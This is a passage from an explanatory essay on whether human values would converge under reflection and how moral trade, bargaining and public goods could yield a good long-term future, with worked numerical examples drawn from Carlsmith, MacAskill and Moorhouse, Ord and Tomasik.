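The safeguards have their own dangers. A world government could become a global tyranny, and Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that such a state might be unusually stable. Its people would have no freer neighbours to compare it with, and it would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could survive by following the rule "Avoid all change". An attempt to give people time to reflect could then cause the early lock-in it was meant to prevent. Assadi suggests that promoting cooperation between states may be more promising than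 promoting a world government.

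## Convergence only among similar minds

If humans survive, keep control of their future and have time to reflect, Daniel needs only humans to converge, not aliens. Convergence among similar minds would be enough for him if it included all humans, but it might include only people who share one outlook.

The view that only similar minds would converge falls between broad convergence and no convergence. It seems modest because it doesn't require a moral truth that every mind could find, but anyone who holds it has to say what makes two minds similar enough to converge.

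### What similar minds would have to share

The obvious candidates are biology, culture, starting intuitions and methods of reflection. We can test each by imagining two people who share it and differ in other ways.

Suppose Ruth has an identical twin, Clara, whom a family of hunters adopted at birth. Both sisters hate pain, enjoy company and would grieve for a lost child. But Clara has loved hunting since she was six and doesn't think a deer's pain counts for much, and their genes don't obviously settle which of them would change her mind. Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* that shared biology can even set people against each other. If Bob and Sally are both complete egoists, each wants things for themselves, so they could be perfect copies of each other and still disagree about who should own the galaxy.

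Sharing a culture may not be enough for convergence either. Unlike a classical utilitarian, a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith observes that the two often think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would leave it empty so that nobody suffers. Disagreeing about one important intuition could outweigh everything they have in common.

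People who share all their intuitions about familiar cases can still disagree about unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. After West Oakland, the lines run to opposite sides of the map. Similarly, if Ruth and Clara agreed about every ordinary case, but Ruth trusted simple principles and Clara trusted her intuitions, they could disagree about the first strange case they considered.

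Finally, suppose Ruth and Marcus share a method of reflection, which Gloor says can be conservative or open-minded. If both are conservative, Ruth guards her conviction that equal pains matter equally, Marcus guards his conviction that people should leave wild nature alone, and they stay apart despite using the same method. If both are open-minded, they are more likely to converge. But Gloor argues that nobody can stay open-minded for ever, because reflection has to produce an answer eventually. What Ruth and Marcus commit to may then depend on what each has read by that point. Gloor notes that even among effective altruists, ethical views cluster by region and reflect what people happened to read first.

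Two conservative people who guard the same convictions will still agree about them after a million years, but only because neither let reflection change them. Their agreement should reassure Daniel only if the convictions were right to begin with.

So none of these similarities seems to be enough by itself to make people converge. The values of two people who shared all of them would probably stay fairly close, but fewer people would converge if they had to be alike in more ways.

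### Reasons to expect humans to agree

Nearly everyone feels fear, grief, affection, resentment and loneliness. People build their idealised values partly from feelings like these, so they start with much the same material. A mind that had never been lonely would have to build its values from something else.

People can also imagine strangers persuading them. Cotton-Barratt's readiness to learn from thoughtful people mostly extends to those from distant cultures, though less strongly. His evidence comes mainly from past philosophers, whose societies differed from his own but also had much in common with it. That sample is probably biased, because people keep reading the philosophers they find persuasive. Being open to persuasion also doesn't guarantee convergence, since if Marcus and Ruth could each persuade the other, they might swap views.

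Christiano guesses that a bargain among humanity's long-term values would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse, which also suggests that human values are fairly close. In *Why might the future be good?*, he says he sympathises with many people's accounts of what they want for the far future, even when it is quite different from what he wants. He also thinks that most people would rather follow their more enlightened preferences than lock in hasty ones, though they are often too sure what the enlightened ones will be. People also seem to care about a wider circle of others once they have met their basic needs and considered more arguments.

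Christiano also gives less weight to the more accidental parts of his own values, which makes him easier to satisfy. He accepts that all his values are accidental to some degree, but he is happier with those that come from his biology than with those that come from his childhood, and least happy with those that depend on his current blood sugar. Someone who feels this way loses less if other humans shape the future, because the values she discounts are largely the ones other humans don't share. She has no similar reason to welcome a future shaped by aliens, who don't share her biology.

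But a factor of 10 doesn't imply that humans would converge. Suppose one person in ten came to share Christiano's values exactly, and everyone else produced nothing he cared about. If they split the galaxies equally, he would consider the result 10 times worse than a future guided entirely by his values. It would also be 10 times worse if nobody came to share his values but everyone used their galaxies in ways he found a tenth as good as his favourite use. His estimate also assumes successful bargaining, so compromise may account for some of his optimism.

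### One attractor or many

Other people expect humans to agree much more closely. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) argues that if a small group of AI developers gains great power over the future, they should make the world safe and then hand the big decisions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals forever. He thinks that if the developers do this properly, it shouldn't matter who they are, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well". An *attractor* is a state that a process reaches from many different starting points, as a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it in.

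Soares guesses that it would make little or no difference whether the future was shaped by his own idealised values or by all of humanity's. His guess depends less on convergence than it seems to, because he suggests that his idealised self would choose to carry out everyone's idealised values. Someone who defers to everybody in this way would produce the same future as everybody would, even if no two people agreed. A dictator's idealised self might not defer to anyone, and then it would matter a great deal who was in charge.

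One commenter replied that there is no single set of values toward which all humans would converge. A defender of the post answered that human brains are very similar, and that people have come to agree about a lot even though modern life is so unlike the conditions they evolved in. The defender expected a lot of convergence on whether slavery is bad and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, where disagreement hardly matters because people can live different lives.

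The defender also thought that the idealised values of everyone whose name starts with a vowel would probably lead to roughly the same future as the idealised values of all humans. That is probably true, but it would hold even if human values varied widely, because a very large and fairly random sample resembles the population it comes from. It is harder to show that the idealised values of a single person would lead to roughly the same future.

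The commenter was thinking mainly about different ways of idealising the same people, rather than differences between people. They thought almost anyone's reflection has many possible stable endpoints, with no neutral procedure for choosing among them. This didn't alarm the commenter, because some procedures might lead to results that are different but about equally good, like a favourite beef stew and a 30-course modernist meal. Other procedures would be bad, such as one that exposed people to extreme stimuli and changed them in ways they wouldn't now endorse. The defender said it was an open empirical question how many arbitrary choices a procedure needs, and guessed that few or none would affect the high-stakes questions.

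Later in the discussion, one participant suggested that an attractor could be a region instead of a point. People use the word "tiger" in slightly different ways, but they understand each other because so few things are almost tigers. Moral views might cluster in the same loose way. The participant added that it doesn't follow that everyone should move to the centre of the region.

This is probably the most plausible version of the middle position. But it helps Daniel only if people anywhere in the region would be fairly happy with what people elsewhere in it would build.

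### Whether a shared human nature is precise enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human preferences are "extremely underpowered" as a way of getting people to agree on a narrow target. Their argument leaves very little room for the view that minds like ours would converge while very different minds would not. If something in the world, such as moral truth, leads minds to the same precise answers, it may well lead aliens there too. Without something like that, human nature is too coarse to produce such precise agreement, and almost nobody converges.

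An invented example shows how similar humans might need to be. Suppose two people will build futures they both find mostly great only if they agree on 20 independent questions, such as what pleasure is and which beings can feel it. The table shows how often a pair would agree on all 20.

| Chance of agreeing on each question | Pairs that agree on all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
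| 95% | 1 in 3 |

If two humans typically have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each question, and a human and an alien have a 50 per cent chance, then two humans are more than 10,000 times as likely to agree on all 20, but such agreement is still very rare. With 100 questions, even a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each would produce full agreement in only about 1 pair in 170. The example is too pessimistic if a future can be mostly great despite a few wrong answers, or if the questions aren't independent. People who agree about what pleasure is, for example, may also tend to agree about who can feel it.

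Carlsmith raises a similar problem for people who worry about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, argues that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless future. For example, if its values left out boredom, it might replay one perfect experience forever. But some of Carlsmith's friends endorse values that would allow this. If they would endorse those values after reflection, Yudkowsky should regard his fellow humans much as he regards an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

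Carlsmith accepts that humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and that they differ less from one another than from AIs, but he asks "how much less is necessary?" He describes reliable convergence among humans as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The complaint is fair, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the hypothesis. He thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that maximizes paperclips. He also suggests that if small differences between humans turn out not to matter much, that would be some evidence about how much the differences between humans and AIs matter.

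### Whether the middle position needs a special cluster

Cotton-Barratt also finds the middle position unlikely. When he forces himself to give numbers, he puts 15 per cent on many humans converging on something that depends on the peculiarities of our species, 40 per cent on each person's idealised values being significantly different, and 45 per cent on humans converging on something that at least some aliens would share. He gives the human-only possibility less weight because he thinks it is more complex. He says the other two each apply one basic pattern to all minds, while this one also requires human minds to be much closer to each other than to other minds.

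However, we already know that human minds are unusually similar, because people have recent common ancestors and nearly identical genes. Every hypothesis has to accommodate this fact, so it shouldn't count against the middle position in particular. Similarity also usually comes in degrees. If agreement declines as minds become less similar, the same pattern applies to all minds, and humans converge only with each other because no other minds are similar enough. Cotton-Barratt's experience fits this, since he feels a stronger pull toward agreement with people from cultures similar to his than with people from more distant ones.

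Suppose, for illustration, that two humans start 1 unit apart, a human and an AI start 5 units apart, and a human and an alien start 20 units apart. Suppose also that the share of possible value each mind finds in the other's ideal future halves with every *h* units of distance, so that for two minds that start *d* units apart, the share is 2^(−*d*/*h*).

| Distance that halves the value (*h*) | Value of another human's future | Value of an AI's future | Value of an alien's future |
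|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 87% |

The same rule produces almost no convergence when *h* is 0.1, convergence mainly among humans when it is 2, and broad convergence when it is 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse's narrow target corresponds to a very small *h*.

The middle position may still be unlikely, because it requires *h* to lie between 1 and 20. Only then would humans find more than half the possible value in each other's futures and less than half in an alien's. Someone who had no idea what *h* was might spread their confidence evenly over every factor of ten from 0.001 to 1,000. They would then put 50 per cent on no convergence, 22 per cent on the middle position and 28 per cent on broad convergence. So 15 per cent may be reasonable, though not because of complexity. If aliens were 200 units away instead of 20, the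 middle position would get 38 per cent.

### What is lost if someone else decides

If *h* is 2, Ruth loses about 30 per cent of the possible value when another human's values shape the future, more than 80 per cent when an AI's do, and nearly everything when an alien's do. Daniel would then need humans, or minds very like them, to stay in control as well as survive. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humans would converge and a 60 per cent chance that they will make the important decisions, the chance that convergence determines what happens is 6 per cent, just below the break-even point of 6.5 per cent in the worked example.

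It is very unclear how similar AIs would be to us. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* criticises the common assumption that AIs will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to prevent it, and suggests that this assumption often comes from the stereotype of a machine that wants only paperclips. Current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which could make them more like us than any alien would be, though they might learn to describe feelings such as loneliness perfectly without ever having them.

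In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will be a mess of badly connected parts, and that their behaviour will depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this sounds like human minds too. If this is a reason to distrust an AI's reflection, it is also some reason to distrust a human's.

If convergence happens only among people with similar outlooks, handing the future to another culture could be almost as bad as handing it to a machine. Each culture would then have a reason to take control before the others did. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to individuals. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might permanently change Ruth's values in some small way. If tiny differences in values were enough to ruin the future, she couldn't trust even her later self, and her present self would have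 to become dictator of the universe. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks several of the assumptions behind it are questionable, including the assumption that small differences are so destructive.

But Ruth's later self might be no safer than a stranger. Suppose that reflection is a random walk, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model. Ruth and the stranger start 1 mile apart, and reflection typically carries each of them 10 miles. Ruth's later self then typically ends up 10 miles from her present values, and the stranger's later self ends up √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05 miles, from them. By choosing her own later self, Ruth gets only half a per cent closer to her present values. If the stranger had started 10 miles away, the distances would be 10 and about 14 miles, so the choice would matter more.

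Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar view about the possibility that people don't converge, which he gives 40 per cent. In that case, he says, what he would eventually want if he started reflecting tomorrow probably isn't very close to what he would eventually want if he started today. A reader objected that this treats people's idealised values as unconnected to their present views, culture or background, and pointed out that some idealised values may be selfish or partial. For example, Ruth's later self would probably still make sure that Ruth had enough to eat, while a stranger might not.

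Ruth could also make her later self more reliable by choosing a conservative strategy, in which she guards the convictions she cares about most. For example, she might guard her view about animals and stay open-minded about everything else. But if she is wrong about animals, she will have given up her best chance of finding out.

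## Compromise between groups that do not converge

Ruth may not need other people to share her values if she can offer them something they want in return for some of what she wants. The future could then be good even if Daniel is wrong about convergence. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this kind of trade the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. Some people must still arrive at good values and want to act on them, but trade could work with far fewer than Daniel hoped for, perhaps as few as one in a million.

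### How moral trade works

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer on modern farms. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty, but he doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed the other's mind, but Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth giving up meat, and Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

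Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose two colleagues each plan to give $1,000, one to a charity that campaigns for gun control and the other to a charity that campaigns against it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both might prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. Ord shows that this can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side, so giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

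Ruth and Marcus have a similar reason to stop campaigning against each other. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a bargain that nearly fits their dispute. Animal welfarists want to end wild animal suffering, even if most habitats disappear, while deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are. Each side is racing to build an AI that could impose its values on everyone, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, each side can expect 50 from the race. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as winning, in which case both sides would get 60 for certain.

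Ord calls what each side expects to get without a deal the default, and neither side will accept less than that. Sometimes no simple option beats the default for both. For example, two people might achieve more by working on one project together, but each may slightly prefer working alone on their own project to helping with the other's. They could toss a coin to choose which project to work on together, or one could help the other in return for a donation to a favourite charity.

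The bargain depends on power because the default does. Wild animals have no power, so they get only what somebody like Ruth demands for them.

Moral trade is rare today, and Ord thinks the main obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, but they could each deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. It is harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, and a contract can't solve that problem. Someone might even start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop.

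Many people seem willing to trade in principle. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. He asked about deals in which people on opposite sides of party politics or abortion would redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to such deals, but people with stronger views were less willing. The main practical worry was whether the other side could be trusted, followed by discomfort about bargaining over principles. When Pelc told people that legislators trade votes, they became less willing to make a deal. It is hard to say whether people would feel the same way about much larger trades, such as trades of galaxies.

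### What advanced AI could change

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make trade much easier. People could make contracts that nobody can break, and have enormous numbers of AI delegates search for deals and work out the details at very little cost. These tools would solve the problem of checking what Paul eats, but they might not show what he would have eaten without the deal unless AI could also predict people's choices very well.

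Some reasons for trade would weaken. Investors, for example, often trade because they disagree about what will happen, and people with excellent advisers would disagree less. But people could still want different things. One group might care especially about our solar system, while another is just as happy with a distant galaxy. One might want resources soon, to help people alive now, while another can wait. Nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a particular galaxy, so cautious groups could sell their claims to groups that don't mind the risk.

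Much of this bargaining might have to happen before people spread through space. Tomasik considers a parliament at the centre of our supercluster of galaxies. Even if representatives travelled as signals at the speed of light, those from the edge would take about 55 million years to arrive, and the parliament's decisions would take as long to travel back. It would also be hard to check whether the inhabitants of a distant galaxy were keeping their promises, because they could destroy the inspectors. He suggests that groups could divide up the territory before launching the first probes, or agree on a compromise for every probe to carry out. But either plan works only if the probes and their successors keep the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard.

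### A majority that needs only one galaxy

Suppose 99 per cent of people have bounded values. They want the Milky Way to become a common-sense utopia, and more galaxies wouldn't make things any better for them. The other 1 per cent are total utilitarians with linear values. The table shows how much of its best possible outcome each group gets if 10,000 galaxies are available.

| Arrangement | Majority gets | Minority gets |
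|---|---|---|
| Each group takes galaxies in proportion to its numbers | 100% | 1% |
| The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest | 100% | 99.99% |

The second arrangement, which follows an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is almost a hundred times better for the minority and no worse for the majority. The minority would need to offer very little in return, perhaps some help with building the utopia, and would do nearly as well as if everybody had come to share its values.

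Forethought's newsletter describes a compromise that might suit Marcus, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies. Ruth would still worry about the rabbits on Earth. But if her concern scales linearly with the number of animals, one planet is a tiny part of what she cares about.

These arrangements work only if the majority doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who needs their own "neck of the woods" to be how they want it and nothing in the rest of the future to be morally repugnant to them. They might find a galaxy full of identical blissful minds repugnant. Moorhouse also contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who would welcome successors with very different values. He thinks these groups might be able to compromise. That would be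 easy if the first group wanted only a place where humanity could continue, but much harder if it wanted humans in charge everywhere.

Bargains also help people with bounded values by giving them more certainty. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. If she has a 1 per cent chance of winning the whole universe, she should trade it for a near-certainty of that one copy. People for whom value grows faster than resources would rather gamble. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to him as all of it, so he would prefer a 50 per cent chance of everything to a guaranteed half.

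### Two views that both want everything

Trade is harder when both groups have linear values. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy their other wants. Altruists may make up a larger share of people with linear values than of the whole population. As a rough guess, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if 1 per cent of all people had altruistic preferences, about 10 per cent of people with linear preferences would be altruists.

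Suppose a majority that wants wisdom controls 90 per cent of resources, and a minority that wants bliss controls 10 per cent. Neither sees any value in what the other wants. Without trade, the majority gets 90 per cent of its best possible outcome and the minority gets 10 per cent.

They might instead create a society whose members are both very wise and very blissful. Suppose this society gives each group 80 per cent of the value it would get from putting the same resources to its own favourite use. The minority puts all its resources into the mixed society, while the majority contributes some of its own and uses the rest for wisdom alone. If *m* is the share of all resources that goes to the mixed society, the minority gets 0.8*m* and the majority gets 1 − 0.2*m*.

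| Share of resources in mixed use | Minority gets | Majority gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no trade) | 10% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 10% | 97.5% |
| 31.25% | 25% | 93.75% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |

Below 12.5 per cent, the minority would be better off without a deal, and above 50 per cent, the majority would be. Anything in between benefits both, so they have to bargain over how to share the gain. *Gains from trade* points out that a clear default lets people use standard solutions from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both give 31.25 per cent here. The post criticises both solutions because multiplying the two gains has no obvious meaning and insisting on fairness usually makes the expected results worse.

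The gains disappear if the mixed use is less than half as good for each group as its own favourite. If it is 80 per cent as good, each unit of resources produces 0.8 for each group, or 1.6 in total, compared with 1 if it goes to wisdom or bliss alone. If it is 40 per cent as good, the total is only 0.8. The minority would then need at least 25 per cent of all resources to go to the mixed use to avoid losing out, but the majority would accept no more than about 17 per cent.

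MacAskill and Moorhouse think good mixed uses are unlikely when each linear view has a very particular idea of what is best. Priya and Tom, for example, would need an experience that was close to both the best serenity and the best ecstasy. This kind of compromise is difficult for the same reason that convergence is unlikely, which is that the target is narrow.

People with similar values may have the least to trade. Suppose two groups both think worship is the most important thing, but they worship different gods and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Each might get a better deal from environmentalists, who don't care which god people worship as long as the forests survive. In politics, Pelc argues, people can trade when each cares a lot about something that hardly matters to the other. Such issues become harder to find as party loyalty comes to determine people's views on everything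 from religion to vaccines.

### Goods that everybody values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that if two groups with linear values hold equal resources, a mixed use can at most double what each group gets. Making everyone a hundred times better off in this way would require one use of resources that was almost ideal for a hundred different sets of values.

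The paper proposes a more promising bargain. Imagine that a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. All of them also value civilisations of happy people, but only a thousandth as much. If they act separately, they all make simulations of themselves, and each gets 1 unit of value. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million thousandths, or 1,000 units. Even very selfish people could therefore benefit from using their galaxies entirely for what they all value.

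Each of them would still be tempted to cheat. If everyone else keeps the agreement, a person who makes simulations of himself gains 1 unit and loses only a thousandth of a unit. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody joins, but one person could block it by refusing. If it needed only 90 per cent of people to join, each could hope to be among the 10 per cent who don't. People might even make themselves stop caring about happy civilisations so that nobody would expect them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that tax everyone to fund shared goods, although some people will have to pay for things they don't value.

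This kind of bargain needs people to share some values, but they don't have to give those values much weight. It could also fund the wrong things if, for instance, people all wanted to punish wrongdoers excessively. Someone who cares a hundred times as much about benefits to their own nation might prefer a deal with a billion compatriots to a deal with all ten billion people on Earth. Some people may not respond to the bargain at all. If they always give the same fraction of their income to good causes, as many seem to now, they won't give more just because each pound achieves more.

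### Threats

The man who starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop is close to making a threat. In a moral trade, both sides think the deal makes the world better. But someone who doesn't care about animals could commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless Ruth gave him resources. Whether or not she agreed, she would probably think the world was worse than if he had never existed. The technology that makes promises reliable could also make his threat believable.

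Even a few threats could do enormous harm if people carry them out. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources, and the other 99 per cent produce as much good as possible. If good and bad count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, so MacAskill and Moorhouse put the loss at only 2 percentage points. But if each unit of bad counts a hundred times as much as a unit of good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing. Bad things might count for this much because suffering matters more than happiness, or because producing them takes far fewer resources than producing the good things that would make up for them.

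Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do. Existing laws forbid threats of violence and many kinds of blackmail, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that groups with very different values could agree on a law that prevented every harmful threat. They haven't studied the problem closely, and few people write about it publicly, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. They still think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

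### Who bargains, by what rules, and when

A view can't benefit from trade if nobody with power holds it. Suppose one person in a million would come to hold the best values. If all eight billion people share power, about 8,000 of them will be able to bargain for those values. If 1,000 people chosen at random share it, there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that even one of them will. (In practice, powerful people aren't a random sample, and they could be better or worse than average.)

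Concentrated power would also prevent the bargain over happy civilisations, which is worth making only if more than 1,000 people take part. But Forethought notes that spreading power doesn't always help. Suppose each person wants only one galaxy for selfish purposes. A dictator with 10,000 galaxies would keep one and could spend the other 9,999 on things that everyone values. If a thousand people shared those 10,000 galaxies, they would keep 1,000 for themselves and leave 9,000.

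Voting can also prevent good bargains. In the first example, the majority might ban people from settling distant galaxies. The minority would then lose nearly everything it wanted, even though the majority would have lost nothing by allowing settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't value these drugs much, but a minority values them highly, and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A minority can sometimes protect itself by trading votes. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who supports several government bills in return for the policy she cares about most.

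People with linear values may get better terms if they bargain early. While Marcus, who wants shrines to himself, is living on £10,000, he values another pound of ordinary spending 50 times as much as a pound for shrines. He would sell £50 worth of future shrines for £1 now, but once he is rich, he will want the full £50. Early bargaining might also be fairer. People who haven't yet reflected don't know what they will come to value, so they may agree to follow a widely accepted way of reflecting that they would reject if they already knew the result.

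But bargaining early is risky for people whose views have few supporters. Tomasik expects concern about wild animals to grow, so he wouldn't want its supporters to accept a poor deal while they are still weak. He compares them to company founders deciding when to sell. Waiting can also be a mistake. Groupon rejected a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that on the stock market. If a movement waits too long, undirected competition may also determine the outcome before it makes a deal.

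### Which kinds of value would do well

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the prospects for a mostly-great future through trade depend on which values are correct and whether people carry out threats. The table summarises their expectations, assuming none of the other obstacles arises.

| Correct values | If people carry out some threats | If society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with bad things subtracted from good before the limit applies | Likely | Likely |
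| The same, but bad things count for much more than good | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear | Uncertain, and unlikely without good mixed uses | Unlikely without good mixed uses |
| Linear, but bad things count for much more than good | Unlikely | Unlikely without good mixed uses |

If good and bad count separately, even a wonderful future can't make up for threats that people have carried out. If there are similar limits on how much good and bad can count, a vast civilisation might reach both, and the total would be about zero. If only the good is limited, the total would probably be negative.

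In 2022, MacAskill thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. According to Forethought's newsletter, this optimism leaves aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend giving some resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because very few would be needed and one of those views might be correct.

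### What compromise does to the case for shaping values

If most people have bounded values, Ruth's campaign matters mainly because it could help get her view represented in the bargaining. Suppose 100 people chosen at random will negotiate over the galaxies. If 1 per cent of the population shares her view, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one negotiator will. If she doubles her support to 2 per cent, the chance rises to 87 per cent. At 10 per cent, it is almost certain, and if one negotiator is enough, she has little left to gain. The future would then be nearly as good as she could want, even without convergence, so Daniel's work on survival would be more valuable.

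If most people have linear values, every additional supporter still matters. When the two groups in the wisdom and bliss example split the gain evenly, the minority got 2.5 times what it could have got alone. The same would be true of a minority with 1 per cent of resources. Trade would make Ruth's campaign 2.5 times as valuable, but it would do the same for a future without convergence, which is part of what Daniel is trying to save. Trade would not change how their projects compare if there were no chance of convergence. If there is some chance, trade helps Ruth's case, because it doesn't raise the value of a future with convergence. In the worked example, the break-even chance of convergence would rise from 6.5 per cent to about 15 per cent.

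Trade also gives Ruth and Marcus a new reason to compete, since the side with more supporters can demand better terms. Pelc points out that moral trade differs from ordinary trade in this respect. Someone who likes blueberries may be glad that other people prefer raspberries, because this leaves more blueberries for her. But however good their bargain, Ruth and Marcus would each still prefer that the other had changed their mind about animals.

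### Cooperation between minds that never meet

Some people think minds could cooperate even if they were too far apart to exchange a message. Your choice could be evidence of a distant mind's choice without causing it, as in Christiano's prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself.

Suppose Ruth can use a galaxy for a private aim that only a few other minds share, or for a shared good that many minds value. She values the shared good a thousandth as much as her private aim. A large enough universe may contain 10 million minds that make decisions as she does and value the shared good, with only 100 of them having her private aim. If she chooses the shared good, she can expect the other minds to choose it too, and she values it wherever they create it. She would get 100,000 times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, which is 100 times better by her own standards. This reasoning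 is called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

Forethought's paper on public goods presents this as promising because it removes the temptation to cheat: if Ruth cheats, she should expect the others to cheat too. Even a dictator with nobody on Earth to bargain with would have a reason to cooperate with minds elsewhere. But people would cooperate only if they thought such minds existed and thought they should treat their own choices as evidence about what those minds would do. Many decision theorists reject the second belief and say Ruth should consider only what she can cause. Nobody knows how closely the choices of different minds are connected, though with enough minds even a weak connection could matter.

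People disagree about whether this would be trade or convergence, because minds that reflect on such a bargain might come to value the shared good for its own sake. One test is what Ruth would do if she learnt that the other minds didn't exist. If she went back to her private aim, she had only been trading. If she still wanted the shared good, her values had changed. In that case, the minds might really converge, but each would have had a small influence on what they all came to value, which it wouldn't have if they were all discovering the same moral truth.

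## Which scenario to act on when convergence is uncertain

Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that minds hardly converge and a 20 per cent chance that they converge broadly. One career would add 1 unit of value if they hardly converge and nothing if they converge broadly. Another would add 10 units if they converge broadly and nothing if they hardly converge. The first would add 0.8 units in expectation and the second 2, so she should choose the second, even though it would add value only in the scenario she thinks is unlikely.

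MacAskill and Moorhouse use this kind of reasoning near the end of their Forethought essay to answer a worry raised by their pessimism about convergence.

### Whether non-convergence is a reason to seek power

If a good future is a narrow target and other people won't come to share Ruth's values, the future will be nearly worthless by her standards unless her own values determine it. So perhaps she should give up campaigning and pursue as much personal power as she can. (Marcus could reason in the same way, and so could an aspiring dictator.)

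MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would be an argument for seeking power if Ruth knew that minds hardly converge, though they think there may be other arguments against it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill hopes that the people in charge when advanced AI arrives will act for everyone's benefit and won't seek power for themselves. But the essay's main answer is that Ruth should act mostly as if minds converge broadly. Having argued that convergence among humans alone is unlikely, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the other two scenarios:

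1. Suppose minds hardly converge. Ruth has a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she had all of it.
2. By successfully seeking power all her life, she might increase her share a hundredfold. The future would then achieve a millionth of that value, so she would have added about one part in a million.
3. Now suppose minds converge broadly. The future looks much better by her standards. Say that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future achieves 10 per cent of the best feasible value.
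4. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 then adds 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also one part in a million. Raising the 10 per cent by one part in a million adds nearly as much.
5. A person who devotes her life to either task can probably do better than this. So the best work does more good if minds converge than power-seeking does if they don't.

### Checking the arithmetic

The figures are roughly right. Power-seeking adds 0.99 millionths, or 0.79 if humanity's chance of survival is also 80 per cent in that scenario, a factor the essay leaves out. The increases in survival and value have to be absolute. If Ruth raised the 10 per cent by a millionth of *itself*, she would add only 0.08 millionths.

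The step from a hundredfold gain in power to a hundredfold gain in value is less secure. A footnote to the Forethought essay explains that Ruth might get a hundred-millionth of the value with a billionth of the power, because she might get to influence the most important decisions and she can trade. The calculation assumes that these advantages still multiply her influence by ten when she is a hundred times more powerful.

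The value she can expect might not rise in proportion to her power. Suppose nine-tenths of it comes from strangers who happen to want some of the same things. Gaining power wouldn't increase their contribution, so it would add only about 0.1 millionths. But power might also bring increasing returns, for example if it won her the deciding vote on a council that allocates galaxies. If a hundredfold gain in power brought a thousandfold gain in value, she would add about 10 millionths, and survival work would have to achieve ten times as much to match it as it would if returns were proportional.

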